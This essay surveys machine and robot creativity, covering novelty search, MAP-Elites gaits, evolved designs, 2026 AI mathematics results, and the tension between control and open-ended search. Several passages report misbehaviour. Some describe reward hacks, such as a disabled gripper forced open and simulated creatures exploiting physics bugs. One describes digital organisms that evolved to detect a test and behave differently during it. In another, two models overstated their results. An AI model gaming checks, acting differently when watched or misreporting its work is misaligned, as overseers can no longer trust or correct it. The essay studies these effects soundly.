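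Opening one jar is weak evidence by this criterion. A better test would take away the spoon or replace the screw lid with a clip. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark of this kind for a two-armed robot. It expands an initial 30 tasks to 200. The instructions give only the goal, such as "pinch the bank card", so the robot must discover that it should first push the card to the edge of the table. Some variants replace the object that made the original solution possible with a different one. Others add a misleading object, such as a soft board that looks like a rigid lever.

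Vision-language-action models trained on demonstrations had some success on the original tasks but struggled with the variants. A policy built on GPT-6 Astra, with no training on the tasks, succeeded about three times as often as the best of those models, but its success rate was still about a fifth lower on the variants than on the original tasks. The benchmark can at most show that a solution is new to the robot, because an AI system had already written a possible solution to each task before any robot tried it.

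Even novelty to the robot is hard to establish for such a policy. *Educational Robotics and Robot Creativity* (Gubenko, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) defines a robot's response as creative if it suits the problem and nobody previously programmed the robot for it. The spoon method easily meets this definition if engineers wrote all the robot's skills by hand. If the robot plans with a language model, the model was probably trained on household tips about stuck lids, so the robot may be reproducing a method from that training even though nobody programmed it.

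In *Alternative Object Use in Adults and Children* (2022), Gubenko and Claude Houssemand locate the creative step in the relation between a body and an object. Psychologists often test creativity by asking people to list unusual uses for something ordinary, such as a brick. Gubenko and Houssemand argue that this test measures how well people can extend what they can do with an object. The possible actions, or *affordances*, depend on the person's abilities as well as on the object. An object's usual function can hide its other uses, an effect called functional fixedness, and its name can reinforce this. In a classic puzzle involving a box of tacks, people's success depends on whether they think of "a box of tacks" or "a box and the tacks".

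On this view, the kitchen robot was creative because it found that a spoon could be used as a lever. A robot with a stronger grip would have had no reason to look for one. The theory also suggests that a robot could miss this use if its vision model passes only the word "spoon" to a planner, which may then generate plans for stirring and scooping but not for prying.

McGregor, Mora McGinity and Griffiths (2015) go further and argue that only agents with bodies, deeply involved in their surroundings, can be truly creative. That seems too strong. A language model that suggested the spoon method to a person would have contributed the same idea as the robot, although it could not have discovered by touch that the lid had loosened. Gubenko and colleagues argue more modestly that robots can be used to test theories of creativity. They list four abilities that the creative process requires: learning,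 reusing knowledge in many settings, changing strategy, and redefining the problem. In 2021, they considered it unclear whether robots could find problems for themselves.

### Responsibility for the consequences

*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) lists ten requirements for genuine creativity, including finding the problem. Zeng argues that new and useful output is not enough, but does not require consciousness or human-like intentions. The machine has to take part in a repeating process of representing its surroundings, noticing what is wrong, intervening, observing the consequences, updating its knowledge and then revising what it pays attention to. Zeng calls the final step *rescoping* and regards it as the main difference between creativity and routine optimisation. The last two requirements are that human values shape the whole process and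 that the machine's effect on people's lives counts in judging it.

The kitchen robot does well on rescoping if it stops looking for ways to grip the lid harder and investigates what is holding the lid down. It does badly on consequences if it never checks whether the spoon chipped the glass. If the jar is a sealed gift for someone else, the robot also fails on values, however clever its method.

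Zeng's examples show that simple programs can meet parts of the framework. One program divides a surface into four-sided pieces for engineering calculations. It adds a piece, checks how the remaining boundary has changed, and treats a badly shaped region as a problem that requires a different move. Zeng says the requirements can be met to different degrees but leaves measuring them to future work, so for now two people could reach different verdicts on the same robot.

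The ethical requirements are the most questionable part. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) recounts that philosophers have long discussed "dark" creativity, such as the invention of new instruments of torture. Some therefore define value as effectiveness for the intended purpose, whether or not that purpose is good. A robot that found an ingenious way past a child lock would be creative by that definition, and much less so by Zeng's. It seems clearer to call the robot both creative and dangerous, because engineers need to know both.

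### How creativity differs from open-endedness

Zeng also holds that open-endedness is not enough for genuine creativity, because a system can keep producing things that are new and learnable without regard to what they mean for anyone. Soros and colleagues compare the two concepts and conclude that they are related but not generally identical. Both require novelty, but the standard definition of creativity also requires value, while the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues also requires learnability, meaning that earlier products help an observer predict later ones.

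Creativity and open-endedness also differ in the novelty they require. A creative act has to be new only once, but an open-ended system must keep producing things that are harder to predict than anything before. Soros and colleagues ask whether researchers would still call a system creative if it quickly ran out of ideas. A person surely still counts as creative after running out of ideas, as with a songwriter who wrote one great song and stopped.

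| What the robot does | Creative by the standard definition? | Open-ended for a person watching it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the spoon method and then nothing new | Yes | No, because the novelty stops |
| Finds many useful methods that have nothing in common | Yes | No, because earlier methods don't help predict later ones |
| Scratches ever more intricate patterns into a worktop, each based on the last | Only if somebody values them | Yes, as long as they keep getting harder to predict |
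| Keeps finding useful and ever more surprising methods that build on earlier ones | Yes | Yes |

Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want open-ended systems to produce things of value to people. But choosing a human observer doesn't guarantee value. The owner of the worktop might find the patterns fascinating to predict and still want the robot to stop.

Doncieux and colleagues bring the two concepts closer together by suggesting that open-ended learning be defined as the ability to continuously generate creative behaviours. Their idea of creativity includes fulfilling a goal, so the scratches would not count unless they served one. A developer who reports "open-ended" learning may therefore mean that a robot's skills are useful, or only that they keep changing in a way people can follow.

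### Which disputes could experiments settle?

Experiments can measure some kinds of value directly, such as whether the jar is open, how long it took and whether the glass is intact. Where value is a matter of taste, researchers usually ask people for ratings. Ismayilzada and colleagues report that non-experts often disagree, and that even when they agree, their ratings don't match those of experts. To address this, researchers commonly pool the judgements of several experts. Such studies can show how much judges agree, but not whose judgement should count. Experts can be wrong for a long time, as they were about Van Gogh.

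A robot's body also makes its creativity harder to judge. Guckelsberger and colleagues warn that people may misjudge the creativity of an agent whose senses and needs are very different from their own. For example, a robot might invent an odd way of holding jars that keeps its motors cool. An observer would see only clumsiness, though a temperature sensor could show the benefit.

The dispute over whether creativity requires intention is partly about what the word "creativity" means, and no experiment can settle that part. *Real-time Learning and Evolution in Robotic Art Installations* (2026) describes evolution as wildly creative, although evolution has no intentions. It makes a similar case for quality-diversity algorithms, which combine novelty with value by searching for many different solutions and keeping the good ones. The philosopher Berys Gaut argues the opposite. He points out that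 movements of the earth's crust produce valuable and sometimes original diamonds, but hardly anyone would call those movements creative. He says that knocking over some paint isn't creative either, even if the paint happens to form a beautiful picture.

Researchers could test whether the robot pried at the lid for a reason by giving it three kinds of jar: sealed jars that somebody wants open, jars with loose lids that somebody wants open, and sealed jars that nobody wants open. If it pries only at the first kind, its behaviour depends on both the goal and the obstacle, and the spoon did not slip under the rim by chance. This would still not show that the goal is the robot's own in Guckelsberger's sense. Researchers could also test how much intention matters to people by showing two groups the same video and telling only one of them that the spoon slipped.

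Guckelsberger and colleagues predict that agents that consistently act to improve their chances of survival will develop more complex forms of creativity than agents that react only when in danger. Researchers could test this by building both kinds and comparing them.

People also disagree about whether the process matters or only the product. *Human-Robot Co-Creativity* calls a robot creative if it produces a behaviour that is new to it *or* reaches one through creative reasoning. By the second criterion, the robot's hundredth use of a spoon could still count if it had reasoned its way there again. Researchers must choose which criterion to adopt, but experiments can reveal a good deal about the process. For example, they could replace the spoon with a butter knife and a rubber spatula. A robot that has learned that prying requires something thin and stiff should pick the knife. With ten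 different pairs of tools, a robot choosing at random would pick correctly every time in only one of 1,024 runs on average. Researchers should record the robot's choices separately from its successes, because it could pick the right tool and then drop it.

Researchers could test whether a method is new to the robot by removing every description of it from the training data, retraining the model and seeing whether the robot still finds it. This would be expensive for a large model, and they would probably miss some descriptions. To test whether the method is new to history, they would have to search archives and patent records. Finding a single earlier example would refute the claim that the method is new, but finding none would only make the claim more plausible.

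## Have self-directed learning systems created anything new?

Learning systems have often surprised their builders, but a surprising result may owe more to the builders than to the machine. Useful questions for each case are who chose the problem, who judged the result, whether anyone had produced it before, and whether it was useful. The best-documented cases with robot bodies come from evolutionary search, in which a program tests many robot controllers, makes copies of the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats the process for many generations.

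### Searching for what is different

An evolutionary search usually scores candidates by how close they come to a goal. Lehman and Stanley argue in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that scoring this way can keep the search from ever reaching the goal. They compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens only after they push them together. They test the idea on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends that stop close to the goal. A robot that enters a dead end scores well, and its descendants tend to stay there because every way out at first leads away from the goal.

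*Novelty search*, the method they propose, ignores the goal and rewards robots for behaving differently from earlier ones:

1. The program sums up each robot's behaviour in a few numbers, such as the position where it stopped.
2. It measures how far that behaviour lies from the most similar ones so far.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the behaviour goes into a permanent archive.
4. The robots with the largest distances produce the next generation.
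5. The program checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

The novelty of a robot x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the archive and the current generation:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Suppose k is 3 and most robots so far have stopped in a dead end 20 centimetres from the goal. Another robot that stops there, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres from its nearest neighbours, scores 3, the average of those distances. A robot that turns round and stops 90 centimetres from the goal, but 30, 40 and 50 centimetres from its nearest neighbours, scores 40. A reward for closeness to the goal would rank the first robot higher.

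In the maze, novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer trials than the same program when it rewarded closeness to the goal. Simulated two-legged robots also learned to walk significantly further under novelty search. At first, a robot can earn a reward by falling over in a new way. Once it has used up the ways to fall, it has to take some steps to do anything different.

Novelty search still depends on people, who decide which features of behaviour count. Describing a robot only by where it stops makes the search manageable, because a huge number of controllers make it stop in the same place. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that novelty search works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large. It also does not favour a robot that does something well over one that does the same thing badly.

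### Keeping the best robot of every kind

*Quality-diversity search* adds that preference. In Mouret and Clune's version, MAP-Elites, people choose a measure of performance and a few features in which they want variety. The features define a grid, with one cell for each combination of values. The search then works as follows:

1. The program generates some random controllers, tests them, and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
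2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a slightly altered copy of the controller there.
3. It tests the copy and works out which cell the copy belongs in.
4. The copy takes that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the present occupant.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of time.

A slow robot can survive as long as no faster one has the same features, and its descendants may be fast robots with different features. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching across all combinations of features together found better solutions for each combination than searching for that combination separately.

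In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a real six-legged robot for injuries nobody had planned for. Performance was walking speed. The features were the share of time each of the six feet spent on the ground, in five steps from 0 to 100%, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. The program simulated millions of gaits and filled about 13,000 cells.

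When the robot's speed drops, it looks for a replacement gait in this map. It tries a gait that the map predicts to be fast, or whose speed is still uncertain, measures the speed with its own depth camera, and revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones. The robot stops searching when a gait it has tried reaches more than 90% of the highest speed it now predicts for any gait. For example, if the highest prediction has fallen to 0.22 metres per second, a gait measured at 0.21 is good enough.

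| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (metres per second) | Gait the robot found (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg cut to half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

For the damaged robots, the search typically took about a minute and eight trials. The same kind of trial and error without the map found no working gait. People had chosen the task, the measure of performance and the six features, but Cully and colleagues got much the same results when they picked six features at random from a list of 63.

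The robot walked again although nobody had told it how, which is strong evidence of a useful invention. Nobody knows whether any of the 13,000 gaits was historically new, because nobody has compared them all with the gaits of earlier robots and insects.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that filled in a map of robot gaits. The team assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground would stay empty, but the search found a simulated robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. It met the requirement partly because the scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had settled into its gait.

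The same collection includes cases from real machines. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light, to see whether evolution would rediscover a well-known design that steers smoothly towards the brighter side. Many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. Spinning looked inefficient, but it still worked at high motor speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots, and left them stuck in corners less often. In the 1990s, Peter Bentley evolved tables after professional designers told him that a computer could not invent one. His program rewarded a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. It produced several designs, one of which was useful enough that people had used it for nearly two decades by 2018. The designs included the ordinary four-legged table, which was not new to history.

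Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 that researchers had sent in, so the collection shows that such surprises happen but not how often.

Recent cases on real robots are more modest. *Real-time Learning and Evolution in Robotic Art Installations* describes *Morphosis* (2025), an artwork in which three ball-shaped robots with silicone skins learn in front of an audience. The robots share a learning program but move differently because their bodies differ. They develop each behaviour in two to five minutes, under a reward that the artists chose, such as one for rocking without rolling away or one based on artificial curiosity. Their learning parameters then return to zero, so no robot can build on what it discovered. In a more practical example, PyRUA-REAL's agent worked out for itself how to push discs into reach. People had set the task, and the trick is useful but hardly new.

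### What AI systems proved in 2026

The best evidence that AI can produce something no one has produced before comes from software. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, a fluid that starts out smooth and at rest can develop a singularity within a finite time. A singularity is a point where the equations stop giving finite answers. Whether one could form was one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026), another OpenAI model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and anyone can rerun that check.

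People chose the problem. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's account that the effort began on 1 September after its researchers heard a rumour. They later connected the rumour with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who they believed already had a solution. OpenAI says it offered to recognise their priority and that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work. A proof checker cannot establish who solved the problem first. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the dispute raised doubts about whether mathematicians can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished research.

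In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. 3-SAT is the basic logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's machine-checked proof and the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. The result matters most to theorists, who had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

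A result can also be new without using new ideas. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used known tools that nobody seems to have applied to this problem before, and that mathematicians cleaned up its argument. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture. The model may therefore have contributed by searching where experts saw no point in looking, as the six-legged robot did.

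| Case | Who chose the problem | Who or what judged the result | New to history? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaits for a damaged robot | Researchers | Measured walking speed | Unknown | Yes, the robot could walk again |
| Elbow walking | Researchers, who thought it impossible | A simulator, then people watching a video | Unknown, but new to the team | Perhaps, for a robot stuck on its back |
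| Evolved tables | Bentley | Formulas for stability and weight, then users | Some clearly not | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's researchers | A proof checker | Yes, but others may have had it first | Yes, to mathematicians |
| Unit distances | Erdős, who posed it | Mathematicians | Yes, with known tools | Yes, to mathematicians |

People posed every one of these problems. The systems had more freedom in how to attack them, and sometimes returned an answer to a different question. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. All of its first 650 ideas failed. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and found a new lower bound concerning the Riemann zeta function instead of a proof. (Another effort proved the hypothesis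 itself with AI in November 2026.)

### Where invention fell short

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) set a problem closer to robotics, asking AI models to invent a way to train other models that would match a recent human method they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of invention.

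The contrast with mathematics probably has several causes. The models and the amount of effort were different. Willison calculates that the text OpenAI's model generated for Navier–Stokes would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Feedback is also more exact in mathematics, because a proof checker can establish whether a proof is correct. Testing a training method takes slow experiments with noisy results. Robot learning has the same problem, and robots wear out and break. So the mathematical results show that AI can find new things, but they are weak evidence that a robot practising in a kitchen will soon do the same.

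### When an invention is also a reward hack

The search that produced the elbow gait also produces results that researchers would call reward hacks. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box. The experimenters disabled the gripper so that the arm could not open or close it, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the search found a fast sweep that struck the box at the right angle to force the gripper's fingers open, so that they gripped the box.

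The experimenters wanted to know what the arm could do without grasping, so the sweep defeated the purpose of their experiment. If the gripper had jammed on a distant planet, its engineers would have welcomed the same movement as a clever repair. If someone had locked the gripper because the box contained something fragile, the movement would have been a safety violation. People would judge the result differently in each situation, even though the search, the score and the motion would be the same.

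Some hacks would fail on a real robot even if people approved of them. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that got free energy from errors in the physics program, by twitching quickly to swim at impossible speeds or by knocking two body parts together to shoot into the air. Others of his creatures obeyed the laws of physics but did not do what he intended. When he rewarded average speed over the ground, they grew tall and fell over. Engineers can identify the physically impossible results by testing them on a real machine, but to judge the others, someone has to decide what the robot is for.

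### Do control and creativity pull against each other?

If inventions and hacks come from the same search, a restriction that prevents one may prevent the other. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that this tension between control and creativity is fundamental. In an ordinary search, the designer rewards something close to the intended result, whereas in an open-ended search the designer can only set up incentives that might lead somewhere interesting, and the agents that emerge may pursue aims of their own. Their example is biological evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction, yet produced people who use birth control. Such indirect incentives make the outcome harder to steer, but they are also the source of the surprising results.

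Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. One lets its scientists study anything and publish everything, and may end up publishing instructions for a weapon. The other assigns every project and restricts what scientists tell one another, and may never make the discovery. The evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia did severe ecological damage and failed to solve the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and leave open whether the tension between control and creativity can be resolved.

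Hughes and colleagues agree that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively without making it less open-ended. But they also argue that safety and open-endedness both require people to be able to understand what the system produces. If its products become too complex, people can neither oversee it nor learn from it, and by the learnability condition it is no longer open-ended for them. Some direction also makes a system more useful, because without it the system might keep producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They want such a system to draw people's attention to its unexpected and important results.

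### Which constraints cost novelty?

The cases above make it possible to test the argument one constraint at a time. Let W be the set of behaviours that people would want and F the set that a rule forbids. The wanted behaviours that the rule costs are

$$(W \cap F)\;\cup\;\{\,w \in W\setminus F : \text{every path to } w \text{ passes through } F\,\}$$

A rule can forbid some good behaviours. It can also stop the search from finding permitted behaviours that are reachable only through forbidden ones. A rule that does neither removes only unwanted results.

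Correcting a simulator comes close to that ideal. After Sims fixed the errors in his physics program, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving that a real body could use. Some physical safeguards also restrict behavior very little. In *Open-Ended Ensemble*, another of the robotic artworks, tentacle-like probes can become completely tangled, but magnetic joints slip before the force breaks anything. The joints leave the robots free to move in ways that nobody planned.

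A rule about behaviour can exclude far more than it seems to. Suppose engineers who dislike the elbow gait require every foot to touch the ground at least some of the time. That leaves only 4⁶, or 4,096, of the 15,625 cells in the six-legged robot's map. When Cully's robot lost its middle left leg, the good replacement gaits lay in the two groups that used that leg least, and this rule would have deleted one of those groups. A rule against turning upside down would exclude the elbow gait and keep nearly everything else, because it forbids what the engineers object to.

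Forbidding setbacks can keep a system from discovering new abilities. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved small computer programs that earned rewards for performing logical operations. The hardest was testing whether two numbers were equal, and about half of the populations evolved the ability to do it. In several of them, the path included changes that made the programs worse, and two of these changes cut fitness by half. A rule that accepted only improvements would have blocked those paths, though the programs might have found others. The robot in Lehman and Stanley's maze likewise had to move away from the goal to reach it.

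Requiring that people understand every result can also exclude new designs. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit that, after 5,000 generations, could distinguish two signals perfectly. It relied on parts that were not connected to the main circuit, apparently through faint electromagnetic effects that a human designer would probably not have considered. A strict demand for an explanation would have excluded it. But the circuit worked only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature, so the demand would also have excluded a product that was not safe to sell.

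A test may fail to remove what it targets if it is run in the wrong place. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so his system tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated those that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted. Randomising the test only partly helped. Ofria solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of organisms reproduced in its ordinary environment, which made the constraint stricter but no broader.

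People can also steer a search by adding preferences instead of prohibitions. Woolley and Stanley tested this in a maze designed to mislead ordinary searches. A person chose the most interesting behaviours on a screen while novelty search supplied variety. Ecoffet and colleagues report that the person's choices made the search more efficient, but warn that the method takes too much human time to use on a large scale.

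Much of the conflict disappears when the search runs in simulation. A simulated robot can crash thousands of times while learning a good gait, and engineers can apply their prohibitions when they decide which results to transfer to a real machine. A robot that learns on its own hardware has to obey them from the first attempt. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test for this harder situation, in which a program must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. To pass, it would have to predict which untried behaviours are dangerous. A cautious program would avoid many harmless behaviours along with the dangerous ones, and would miss any discoveries they could have led to.
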